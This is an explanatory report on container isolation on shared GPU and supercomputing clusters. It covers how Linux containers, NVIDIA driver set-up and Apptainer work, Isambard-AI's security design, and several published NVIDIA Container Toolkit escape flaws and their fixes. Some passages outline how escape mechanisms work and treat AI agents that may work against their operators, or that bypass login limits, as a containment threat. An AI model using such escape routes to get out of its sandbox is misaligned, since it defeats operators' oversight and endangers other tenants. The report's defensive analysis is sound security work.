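# Whether shared host GPU drivers weaken container isolation on AI and supercomputing clusters

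## What a container on a GPU cluster shares with its host

A GPU cluster is a group of networked computers fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Universities, companies and governments use these clusters to train and run AI models and to run scientific simulations. Because the hardware is expensive, many people usually share it. Many operators run each person's work in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, users and network. The host is the physical machine the container runs on, together with its operating system. Every container on a host uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full control of the machine. A container that computes on a GPU also uses the host's GPU driver and often the host's network stack.

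Operators accept this sharing because it is efficient. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, tells users of its Campus Cluster that containers, unlike virtual machines, share the host's kernel and therefore "suffer practically no overhead". Users can also make any GPU they see on the host available inside the container by adding one option to the command.

The question is whether a container that shares so much with its host can confine code that the operators do not trust. A container escape occurs when code inside a container gains unauthorised access to the host or to other containers. The people and organisations sharing a cluster, known as its tenants, may have very different things to lose. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of Isambard-AI, the UK's national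 AI supercomputer in Bristol. The team built and evaluated an environment for medical data under strict governance, and also built a sandboxed service for hosting AI models, meant for users at the UK AI Security Institute.

### How Linux builds a container

A program must use system calls to open a file, send a packet or start another process, and the kernel carries out these calls with its own privileges. Each system call is therefore a point where an untrusted program can feed input to code that controls the whole machine. Together, all such points make up the kernel's attack surface.

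gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation of an open-source sandbox for containers, describes how an attack through this surface usually goes. A hostile program opens some files or sockets and passes the kernel malformed arguments, or runs several threads against each other so that the kernel takes a step out of order. If the kernel code has a bug at that spot, the program may gain control of memory that belongs to the system, and from there it can often work its way to the rest. Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux flaw, was a race condition of this type. According to gVisor, such bugs are readily fixed but are also the most common form of exploit.

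Linux has no single feature called a container. Container software assembles one from several kernel mechanisms, chiefly namespaces, cgroups and seccomp filters.

A namespace gives a group of processes what looks like its own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover mount points, process numbers, network devices and ports, user and group numbers, the machine's name, certain clocks, channels for messages between processes, and the root directory of the cgroup hierarchy. None of them gives a container its own kernel or GPU driver.

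Cgroups (control groups) limit the resources a group of processes can use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes caps on the number of processes, the processor cores they may use and the resources they may hold on fast network cards. Cgroups can also restrict access to device files, the special files such as /dev/nvidia0 through which a program talks to a driver. When a process tries to create, read or write a device file, a small program attached to the cgroup receives the device's type and number and the kind of access requested, then allows or refuses it. An operator can use this check to block a container's access to a GPU, but the check does not limit the commands a container sends once it has access.

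Seccomp filters come closer to that. A filter inspects each system call before the kernel carries it out, and can allow it, refuse it or kill the process. It can check the call's number and arguments, but it cannot follow an argument that is a pointer (the memory address of further data), because another thread could change that data between the check and the use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents the filters as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

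### Containers and virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, which runs on partly or wholly simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to confine each one to its own memory. A program that exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of the guest, but it needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the code that simulates the devices, to reach the host. A container uses the host's kernel, so a program in a container that exploits the same bug gains control of the host's kernel directly.

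Virtual machines can still be insecure. According to gVisor, the code that simulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and a bug in it carries the same risks. POPSS, a processor-level flaw cited in the same source, affected the Xen hypervisor as much as ordinary operating systems. The advantage of a virtual machine is that it exposes little of the host, but a badly configured one can expose a lot.

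### The two halves of a GPU driver

A GPU driver has two parts. In NVIDIA's terms, these are the user-mode CUDA driver, a library that runs inside the application, and the kernel-mode device driver, which runs in the kernel (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs). They are usually called the driver libraries and the kernel driver, respectively. All components of the stack must match versions within a release, so container software usually mounts the host's driver libraries into the container.

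The kernel driver consists of several modules. NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists five, including nvidia.ko, the main one, and nvidia-uvm.ko, which gives the CPU and GPU a single address space. An application reaches them by opening a device file and issuing ioctls, which are system calls for device-specific commands. A single ioctl can stand for hundreds of different operations. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues explain in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* that an ioctl carries a reference to the open device file, a request number that selects the function, and either a number or a pointer to a structure whose layout the driver defines.

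A seccomp filter can read an ioctl's request number but not the structure the pointer refers to, which holds most of what the driver will act on. Blocking ioctls entirely would leave the container unable to use the GPU. The operator therefore has to let untrusted code send requests to the kernel and can check only part of what it sends.

The driver at the other end of the channel is also a concern. Metzger and colleagues report that one of the GPU drivers in the Linux kernel has more than three million lines of code. They also cite a Google count of nine previously unknown flaws that attackers used to gain privileges on Android in 2023, four of which were in GPU drivers. That figure is for phones and does not carry over directly to data centres, but the structure is the same, since all major operating systems run the low-level GPU driver with kernel privileges. Metzger and colleagues add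 that such drivers are often closed source, which rules out independent audits. This is less of a problem with NVIDIA, which now publishes the source of its kernel modules with every release, although the oldest GPUs still depend on closed ones.

Drivers run in the kernel mainly for speed. Metzger and colleagues moved a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs out of the kernel and ran it as an ordinary process. General computing benchmarks took 7.9% longer on average and 48.2% longer in the worst case. The system was experimental and used a small GPU, so these results are weak evidence about the slowdown on an AI cluster, but they suggest that vendors could choose to run drivers outside the kernel.

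### Direct access to memory

A GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the processor, using direct memory access (DMA). The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* treats this as the greatest risk a device poses to system integrity, because a device with unrestricted access to memory can overwrite anything in it. The usual safeguard is an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access.

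The IOMMU provides its strongest isolation with virtual machines. In passthrough, where a virtual machine gets direct control of a physical GPU, the hypervisor sets the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that virtual machine's memory, according to Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms*. Even then, some devices on the same bus can exchange data without going through the IOMMU, so Linux assigns devices in groups and may not be able to isolate each one separately.

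The host's kernel driver still controls the GPU when programs run in containers. An IOMMU normally distinguishes only between devices, so it cannot by itself stop two containers on the same GPU from accessing each other's data. The GPU's own page tables, which the kernel driver maintains, keep that data separate by recording what memory each program on the GPU may access. An attacker who controls those tables could map other users' memory into a GPU program and have the program copy it out.

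Containers on the same host still share a driver when the GPU is split in hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into several smaller ones. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of attacks across such partitions, assumes that each tenant has a separate partition and a separate container, which it describes as the strongest separation available on machines with ARM processors. All of those containers still share the nvidia.ko driver.

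### What isolation must protect, and from whom

Isolation on a shared cluster has to prevent a job from taking over its host, reading or altering other tenants' data, or disrupting their work. It also has to protect the cluster's control systems, which manage logins, job placement and file access, because an intruder who takes them over doesn't need to break into machines one at a time.

*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Austrian cluster whose public web service holds no cluster credentials. The service only records requests, such as adding a member or granting remote access, and a separate program on the cluster side carries out those that someone has approved. This protects the control systems from an attacker who comes in through the website, but a container escape would come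 from the compute nodes.

How strong the boundary must be depends on what runs behind it.

Buggy code from a trusted user needs the least isolation, because the boundary only has to stop accidents, such as a job that spawns processes without end, fills the memory or writes to the wrong directory. User accounts, file permissions and cgroups handle most of these.

Code from an unknown user needs stronger isolation, because the user may be malicious or may have unknowingly installed a malicious package. The operator has to assume that someone will try to exploit a published flaw on any host that still lacks the patch, and perhaps an unpublished flaw as well.

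The strongest boundary is for code written or steered by an AI system that may work against its operators. Such a system could look for flaws and try many approaches over a long job, all with legitimate access to a GPU. To contain hostile agents of this kind, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) ran all agent activity in virtual machines, with the GPUs passed through behind an IOMMU. It ruled out containers because they share the host's kernel and are open to kernel exploits.

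### Two views of the shared kernel

Many security specialists think a shared kernel is no boundary between tenants who are hostile to each other. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* explains that a flaw in the host kernel or in the software that runs containers could let a process escape, and that clusters with several tenants or untrusted code are more exposed. Edera's *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle of Isolation* quotes an advisory by the security company Wiz on a critical flaw in NVIDIA's software. Wiz wrote that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that designers should assume a vulnerability exists and add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Google and Edera both sell sandboxing, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because one bug that every container can reach puts every container on the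 host at risk.

People who run research clusters tend to accept this sharing because they know their users, patch their systems and need the speed. Apptainer, formerly Singularity, is the container system most closely associated with supercomputers. *Maintaining Open Source Singularity Since 2017* (Hughes, 2018) gave its base assumption as "Untrusted users running untrusted containers". The accompanying promise was limited to preventing users from using a container to become root (the all-powerful administrator account) or to reach data that belongs to others. Apptainer runs each container as an ordinary process under the user's own account. One of its stated principles is "Favor integration over isolation", so containers can easily use GPUs, network file systems and fast interconnects, and by default they share the host's process and network namespaces.

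The Austrian cluster supports this view. The equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff run it, and its users log in with accounts from their home institutions. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues let command-line jobs run directly on the host unless the user names a container image, which they consider acceptable on a "semi-trusted research cluster". However, they rejected Docker for users' jobs because anyone with access to its background service, which runs as root, effectively has root access to the machine. They also offer virtual machines to users who need stronger isolation.

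Some designs claim more isolation than their mechanisms can provide. *GPUnion* (2025), a design for sharing GPUs across a campus, states that containers guarantee isolation from the host and from neighbouring jobs. It relies on namespaces, cgroups, seccomp and an allow-list of trusted base images. The allow-list restricts which images a container can start from, but not the code a user then runs inside it, and that code still makes system calls to the host's kernel.

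Apptainer's developers acknowledge that more announced vulnerabilities have been exploitable through the kernel's namespace code than through Apptainer and its predecessor, and that urgent patches mean extra work and can disrupt operations. Whole-node allocation, which gives each job a complete machine, is probably the best argument on this side, since a program that escapes its container then shares the host with no other tenant's job. But it is wasteful for small jobs, and the Austrian cluster can split its largest GPUs with MIG to serve many small tenants.

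The two camps disagree more about how far to trust tenants than about the technology. Neither camp denies that a kernel flaw can let code escape a container. Operators of research clusters assume that no vetted user will exploit such a flaw before it is patched, which is often reasonable among colleagues. That assumption is harder to justify when a vetted user hands the job to an AI agent that nobody has vetted.

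### Where the sharing can fail

A job uses the shared parts of a cluster in sequence. Before the job starts, set-up software on the host builds the container and connects it to the GPU, often with root privileges. A flaw in this software can let a malicious image take control of the host, and operators can usually fix it with an update. Once the job is running, its commands go to the kernel driver, which operators can either patch or keep untrusted code away from. The job's GPU code then runs on hardware that other tenants may be using at the same time. A software update may not fix a weakness in that hardware, so the operator may have to give each tenant a whole GPU.

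Finally, containers share the host's network. Fast clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between machines' memories without the kernel handling each message. The kernel's usual network isolation therefore does not apply to this traffic. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues had to adopt modified drivers and libraries before containers on the same node could have separate identities on the fast network.

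## How a cluster container gets the host's GPU libraries

A container starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds a program and the software it needs. An image for GPU work usually includes an AI framework such as PyTorch and much of NVIDIA's CUDA software. It normally leaves out the driver libraries, because they must match the host's kernel driver and the person who builds the image can't know which version that will be. Container software therefore adds the host's driver libraries at launch, along with the device files.

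### The launch, step by step

Docker, the best-known container system, uses the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect containers to GPUs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the chain of programs that does this.

Launching a container with GPU access begins with a request for GPUs. A Docker user names them in a command option or an environment variable, which is a setting that a program inherits when it starts. Kubernetes places containers across many machines. Its users specify the number of GPUs in the job's description, and a plug-in on the chosen machine picks the devices. Supercomputer users usually ask a job scheduler such as Slurm, which assigns machines and GPUs before any container exists.

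Docker next calls nvidia-container-runtime, a thin wrapper around runC, the standard program that builds containers out of namespaces and cgroups. The wrapper adds a hook to the container's specification and then hands over to runC. The hook is a program that runC must run after it creates the container and before it starts the user's program. It reads the container's configuration, works out which GPUs to include and calls a tool named nvidia-container-cli to add them. Docker's background service runs as root, so in the usual configuration these programs do too.

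The tool finds the driver libraries on the host and mounts them in the container, so the container uses the host's own files rather than copies. A setting determines which groups of libraries the tool mounts. CUDA programs need the "compute" group, and other groups cover monitoring tools, graphics and video.

The container also needs device files and permission to use them. *Container NVIDIA GPU*, a post on a personal blog, lists seven device files that a container with four GPUs may read and write under its cgroup rules. Four are for the GPUs, /dev/nvidia0 to /dev/nvidia3. The others are /dev/nvidiactl, for general control, and two files for the module that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. An operator can leave out the numbered files of GPUs that belong to other jobs, but a CUDA program needs the control file and the main memory-management file whichever GPU it uses. All GPU containers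 on a host therefore reach the same kernel driver through those two files.

The libraries are now in place, but the program may not find them. Linux programs look up shared libraries in a cache file, and the image's cache predates the new libraries. The set-up software refreshes the cache by running a system program called ldconfig on the container's files. This step carries some risk because ldconfig runs with root privileges on files that the image's author chose.

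NVIDIA has tightened this step several times. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the toolkit now by default accepts only the host's ldconfig, not one supplied by the image, and runs a virtual copy of it. A later change put the refresh in isolated namespaces. Wiz reported a critical flaw in this toolkit, so these precautions address a real risk.

Finally, runC starts the user's program with the container's limited rights, and the set-up software is no longer involved. The program loads the CUDA driver library, which opens the device files and sends the first ioctls to the kernel driver.

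According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since version 1.18.0 of the toolkit the runtime by default generates a description in the Container Device Interface (CDI) format at launch. CDI is an open standard for listing the device files, mounts and settings that a device requires. runC can use this list to make most of the mounts itself. The process still uses hooks, though the latest changes let operators disable individual hooks and skip the cache refresh when the toolkit finds no driver libraries.

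### Why the libraries must match the kernel driver

Linux keeps its ordinary system calls stable for many years, so a container built on an old Linux distribution usually runs on a new kernel. But NVIDIA develops and releases its driver's library and kernel driver together, and can change the layout of the data structures they exchange from one release to the next. A mismatched library could put a memory address where the kernel driver reads a size, causing a crash or worse, so the kernel driver checks the library's version and rejects a mismatch.

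A container can carry a different CUDA toolkit from the one on the host. Apptainer's *GPU and other Device Support* requires only that the host's card and driver support the CUDA version for which the developer compiled the application. Under NVIDIA's forward-compatibility scheme, an image can also bring a newer CUDA driver library for use with an older kernel driver on supported hardware. NVIDIA has to test and maintain this exception, and ordinary launches take the library from the host.

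Libraries borrowed from the host can be incompatible with the container because they depend on the C library, which nearly every Linux program uses. According to Apptainer, errors can occur when the container's C library is older than the host's, and sometimes when it is much newer. Within those limits the method works well. For example, a user can run an Ubuntu 24.04 container on a host running the much older Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.

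Sharing the host's libraries also makes it easier for operators to apply security patches. When they update the driver on a host, every container launched afterwards gets the new libraries without anyone rebuilding an image. If each image had its own driver libraries, an urgent patch to the kernel driver would break every image at once, and operators would have a reason to delay the patch.

### Why a read-only library is not a hole

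Mounting a host driver library read-only inside a container does not breach the container's isolation. The library runs in the process that loads it, with the same user account, namespaces and seccomp filters. An attacker might use malicious data to exploit a bug in the library and take over that process, but an attacker who can already run code in the container gains little from this. Such an attacker also doesn't need the library to reach the kernel driver, since any program in the container can open the GPU's device file and issue ioctls directly.

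According to Apptainer, Intel's Gaudi AI accelerators need device files from the host but no software. A Gaudi container has no host driver library in it, yet its programs still send commands to a driver in the host's kernel.

Mounting the host's libraries read-only matters because a container that could change them could plant code that other jobs, or the host's own root programs, would later load. *Container Support*, a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology guide to running clusters, describes mounting the host's software directories read-only for a more modest reason, to prevent accidental changes. It also describes mounting them so that no program stored there can gain root's rights when a user runs it.

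The host is exposed during the set-up step before the program starts and through the device files that the program can use afterwards, rather than through the library itself.

### Set-up as root and set-up as the user

Supercomputing centres have mostly avoided Docker because it relies on a service that runs as root. Their container systems try to do the same job with fewer privileges, using a setuid-root program or a user namespace. A setuid-root program runs with root's rights whoever starts it, and should give them up as soon as it has built the container. A user namespace lets a user appear as root inside the container while remaining an ordinary user to the rest of the system.

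| Container system | Root service in the background | Rights during GPU set-up | How the user asks for GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker with NVIDIA's toolkit | Yes | Root | Docker option or environment variable |
| Apptainer, setuid installation | No | Root for part of the set-up | `--nv` |
| Apptainer, rootless | No | The user's own | `--nv`, `--nvccli` or a CDI name |
| podman-hpc | No | The user's own | `--gpu` or a CDI name |
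| Enroot | No | The user's own | Through Slurm, with the Pyxis plug-in |

Apptainer's `--nv` option does a simpler version of what NVIDIA's toolkit does. It makes the device files available, mounts the host's libraries from a list that the administrator can edit, and sets the `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` variable so that programs search the mounted libraries first, without a cache refresh. The option can't load missing parts of the driver. On an ordinary host, a setuid-root program loads these when they are first needed, but Apptainer blocks programs in the container from gaining privileges, so an administrator may have to load them in advance.

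Apptainer can also call NVIDIA's set-up tool through an experimental option, `--nvccli`. Apptainer blocks this option in the privileged mode of a setuid installation "for security reasons", so the tool runs with the user's rights rather than root's.

Podman-hpc is a wrapper around Podman, a container system with commands much like Docker's but no background service. *Podman-HPC*, a guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), shows users how to request GPUs by a CDI name or a short option. Enroot comes from NVIDIA. According to HKUST, it is unprivileged and needs no root service, and a hook chooses driver libraries based on the user's settings.

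Sarus, another runtime for supercomputers, can still use NVIDIA's standard method, running the same hook as Docker at the same point in the launch, according to Sarus' *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook*.

A flaw in set-up software can give an attacker the whole host if the software runs as root, but little that the user didn't already have if it runs as the user. This is a strong argument for rootless systems. However, these systems depend on user namespaces, and the kernel code that implements them is prone to flaws. Rootless operation also weakens administrators' control over which containers may run. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, part of the documentation for a sandbox for AI coding agents, notes that users who can create user namespaces can compile their own Apptainer and ignore the administrator's restrictions.

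The choice of container system matters much less once the job has started, because a rootless container sends its ioctls to the same kernel driver as a Docker container does.

### What Apptainer shares by default

By default, Apptainer containers share more of the host than the GPU requires, including its process list, its network and the user's home directory. According to *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, they also share the host's temporary directory and inherit the user's environment variables, which may contain passwords or access tokens. The paper also reports that Apptainer applies no seccomp filter unless someone requests one.

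These defaults follow from Apptainer's principle of integration over isolation. Many jobs need shared file systems, fast networks and Slurm, and a container with its own private network can lose contact with the service that authenticates users to Slurm. Apptainer is meant to make software run the same way on different clusters, which requires replacing the host's software but not isolating the container from the host.

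*Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* concludes that a default Apptainer container is barely more isolated than a program running directly on the host. Its author is promoting a competing tool and says the comparison isn't a formal audit, but the conclusion seems right for anything the user can already reach. For example, code in such a container can read the user's SSH keys, which isn't a container escape because the container had access to them from the start. The `--containall` option gives the container an empty home directory and its own process list, but the network stays shared.

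Limits on which GPUs a container can use are similarly weak. The `--contain` option reduces the device files in the container to a minimum, but `--nv` then adds every NVIDIA device on the host. Users can set a variable to limit which GPUs a CUDA program can use, but the program can change that variable from inside the container. The variable helps cooperative programs avoid each other's GPUs, but it doesn't stop a hostile program. A cluster that shares machines between users has to enforce the limit elsewhere, usually with a device cgroup that the scheduler sets.

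### An example: Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 superchips, each of which joins an Arm processor to an H100 GPU. *Isambard-AI*, a 2024 account of the design by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, describes nodes (individual machines) with four superchips and four network cards each. Each card can carry 200 gigabits per second, so a node can send 100 gigabytes per second.

To use that capacity, a container needs the GPU libraries as well as versions of NCCL and MPI that suit the machine's Slingshot network. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and MPI is a standard system for passing messages between processes. BriCS's *Using Containers* explains that the host's versions of both go in a separate directory, /host/, so they don't interfere with the container's own software.

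BriCS's *Apptainer Multi-node* describes a test that uses two nodes and eight GPUs. The user loads a software module that gives Apptainer a list of host directories to mount, then requests the nodes and GPUs from Slurm. Slurm starts Apptainer on each node with the `--nv` option, and Apptainer mounts the GPU driver libraries, device files and network software. Inside the container, a script named `adapt.sh` adds the directories under `/host/` to the search paths for programs and libraries, then starts the test. The GPUs exchanged data at almost 91 gigabytes per second, close to the limit of the network cards.

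Mismatched libraries greatly reduce bandwidth. According to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a result well below about 23 gigabytes per second means that NCCL isn't using Slingshot, usually because a plug-in is missing or built for a different version of CUDA or NCCL.

With podman-hpc, a single option mounts the same software and makes adapt.sh the first program to run in the container. BriCS's *Podman-HPC Multi-node* warns that users who want the image's usual start-up program have to launch it themselves. Other centres do much the same. Sigma2's *NCCL and apptainer on Olivia*, a guide for Norway's Olivia supercomputer, tells users to put a basic NCCL in the image to compile their programs and replace it with the host's version when they run them.

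None of these mounts gives the container new powers over the host. The script and the libraries run with the user's permissions, and users of Isambard-AI cannot become root outside a container. The container reaches the kernel drivers for the GPU and the network card through the device files, as it would on any cluster.

One example also suggests that the scheduler enforces GPU limits. In BriCS's *Apptainer (formerly Singularity)*, a job that requests one GPU starts a container with `--nv` and lists the GPUs it finds. Only one appears, although the node has four and `--nv` brings in all their device files. A device cgroup is the most likely explanation, because the listing tool ignores the variable that limits which GPUs CUDA programs can use.

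### How Isambard-AI's designers tried to secure it

The machine has to serve academic researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* that traditional security based on virtualisation and isolation "cannot be readily adopted" there. Users expect applications to run across thousands of GPUs at full hardware speed. The designers still had serious threats in mind. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues name sponsored hackers and corporate espionage.

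The designers concentrated on controlling who can enter the system and which parts they can reach. They divided it into zones with separate networks. Users log in through an access zone in a public cloud, which issues short-lived credentials tied to a person's role in a project. Jobs run in a computing zone that nobody can reach directly from the internet. Administrators use a separate management zone, with separate accounts and physical security keys, and no single account has root access to everything.

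A security zone collects logs from the other parts of the system, and an outside company, NCC Group, monitors for threats around the clock. People outside the Isambard team can also use a "kill switch" to cut off one user's connection or, in an extreme case, everyone's.

These controls could limit the damage from a container escape. An intruder who took over a compute node would still have to cross the boundary around the management zone, and might set off an alarm. But none of the controls separates a job from the kernel of the node it runs on. An attacker with a valid account, or malicious software inside a valid user's job, is already past most of them.

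Alam and colleagues reported that multi-tenancy on the supercomputer itself was still in progress and that encryption was not yet common on high-performance networks and file systems. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described the management software's separation of tenants as "soft" and said there were plans to harden it. They also considered it necessary to partition users who share a node.

### What has changed since 2024

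BriCS's current guides still have users run GPU containers directly on the host. An older guide, *Singularity Multi-node*, used Apptainer's predecessor but mounted network software under /host/ in the same way. The service for the AI Security Institute that Watson and colleagues described in 2026 is an addition for particular users and hasn't changed the ordinary route for everyone else. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions that the institute used the machine to study data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

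Access rules are now more specific. Login certificates last 12 hours, and users may not leave sessions running to get around that limit. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* states that any attempt to bypass it, "including by AI agents", violates the terms of access. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* advises people to keep an agent on their own computer, review the commands it suggests and run them by hand. Both rely on users to follow them. BriCS also hides other people's jobs in the scheduler to protect confidentiality and discourage misconduct.

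Jobs from different users can still share a node, each with its own superchips, so an escape from one job could expose up to three other jobs. A user can prevent this with Slurm's `--exclusive` option, which reserves the whole node, but the job is then charged for all four superchips even if it uses one. BriCS's *Slurm* guide recommends the option for jobs that are sensitive to noise from other tenants, and says to use it only when the workload requires it.

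## Escapes through the software that sets up GPU containers

The software that connects a container to a GPU often runs as root on the host and has to handle files and settings from the container's image. Whoever built the image therefore supplies input to a program with full control of the machine. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found several flaws in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit handles such input, and some let a container take over its host.

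### Privileged programs and untrusted files

Before a container starts, its files are in an ordinary directory on the host. A set-up program running as root can open any file inside or outside that directory. The directory may contain symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another path. If the program follows a link that leads out of the directory, it acts on the host's files with root privileges.

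The program can check where a path leads before using it, but the check fails if an attacker can change the path in between. This flaw is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. An image can also define environment variables, some of which alter how Linux programs run, including any host program that inherits them. According to Wiz, the toolkit's hook runs before the container's main security restrictions take effect.

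Ordinary container software has the same problem. In *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access*, Velasco describes three flaws in runC that involve redirecting a file while runC is using it. Any of them could let an attacker break out of a container, whether or not it uses a GPU. Adding a GPU means the host does more privileged work on the image's files.

### CVE-2024-0132

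Wiz found CVE-2024-0132, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, in versions 1.16.1 and earlier of the toolkit. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), published on 26 September, classes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that a specially crafted image could exploit in the toolkit's default configuration.

The flaw was in the toolkit's support for forward compatibility. The toolkit looked for newer CUDA driver libraries in the image, worked out where their paths led, and later mounted them in the container's standard library directory. A malicious image could change where a path led before the mount.

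As a result, the container could read the host's entire file system. It couldn't write to those files, but Wiz could still take full control of the host through another service running there. Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers.

The flaw could also expose host files inside the gVisor sandbox, although Wiz had to adapt the last stage of the attack on some Linux distributions. gVisor intercepts a running program's system calls, which doesn't help if the host has already mounted the wrong files.

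NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.16.2. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) reports that the flaw also affected versions up to 24.6.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing drivers and the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. A minor companion flaw, which NIST's *CVE-2024-0133 Detail* scores at 3.4, let a crafted image create empty files on the host. In another related flaw, CVE-2024-0134, links that the toolkit created as the container started could lead outside the container's own files. NVIDIA fixed that flaw in version 1.17.0.

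### CVE-2025-23359

The first patch for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details because NVIDIA's security team had realised that attackers could bypass the patch. The bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-23359 and has a severity score of 8.3. Yupeng (2025) credits Lei Wang of Huawei with finding it and lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3 as affected.

The patch had restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link. According to Yupeng, an attacker could bypass this restriction by using storage shared between containers and exploiting a race condition. The result was much the same as before: host directories appeared read-only in the container, and the attacker might then be able to escape.

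NVIDIA's second fix, in version 1.17.4, changed the toolkit's default behaviour rather than only adding another check. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) records that the toolkit no longer mounts the image's compatibility libraries in the standard library directory by default. Operators can restore the old behaviour, but Wiz advises against doing so in production.

The bypass was published about four and a half months after the original flaw. During that time, an operator who had promptly installed the first patch was still vulnerable to anyone who knew how to bypass it.

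### CVE-2025-23266, or NVIDIAScape

NVIDIA restored forward compatibility in version 1.17.5, this time through a dedicated hook. That hook caused the next serious flaw, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran with high privileges on the host but inherited environment variables from the container's image. A malicious image could therefore make the hook load the image's own code and run it as root on the host. The attack didn't depend on a race condition, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.0 with low attack complexity. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't upgrade at once could disable the hook.

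Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk to AI services, whereas Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it important rather than critical, mainly because of what an attacker needs beforehand. These assessments are compatible because a cloud service that runs any image a customer uploads already gives the attacker most of what the flaw requires, while a company that runs only its own images doesn't.

An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the GCVE entry, recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025. A statistical forecast from October 2026 in the same entry puts the chance of exploitation over the following 30 days at about 3%. That is higher than for most catalogued flaws, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack on a particular cluster.

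Version 1.17.8 also fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in the hook that refreshes the container's library cache. The hook could follow links in a crafted image and overwrite files on the host. Li (2025), in *CVE-2025-23267*, warns that this could lead to a container escape, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* rules out code execution and says the harm is limited to altered data or a denial of service.

Li's warning seems reasonable, because an attacker who can overwrite the right system file can often get code to run later. But both sources give a severity score of 8.5, which is based on only limited tampering and no loss of confidential data, and that fits Red Hat's view better. NVIDIA had already moved this hook into isolated namespaces in version 1.17.7, but that version was still vulnerable.

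### Flaws and reports in 2026

On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use race in the toolkit. According to the record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the flaw has a severity of 8.5 and could allow code execution, privilege escalation and data tampering. It affects the toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. An attacker needs only low privileges, but the attack is complex.

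Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators had to update. Amazon released a corrected package for its own Linux distribution on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). Operators who relied on that package could not get the fix until 19 days after the flaw became public.

NVIDIA had already tried to make the toolkit's file handling safer. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1* lists a switch to `os.Root`, a Go language feature that keeps file operations inside a chosen directory. This suits the problem, but it protects only the operations that use it, and the 2026 race also affected later versions.

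Public bug-bounty reports add little to this evidence. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* lists 14 reports from August 2025 to May 2026, several of which claim container escapes through CDI hooks. Ten were pending, three were duplicates and one had been closed by its reporter, so none appears as confirmed. Anyone can file a report, and a duplicate shows only that someone had made a similar claim earlier. The listing suggests that people are searching this code for flaws, but it doesn't show how many real flaws remain.

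### Set-up flaws and driver flaws

The toolkit runs in user space, outside the kernel. The attacks on it described above use files and settings during a container launch and don't require sending malformed commands to the GPU driver. They are therefore not evidence that the kernel driver is weak, and a cluster with a flawless kernel driver would still have been vulnerable to NVIDIAScape.

These escapes also provide little evidence about whether a running container can break through the kernel's isolation. In the NVIDIAScape attack, the host ran the attacker's code outside the container from the start.

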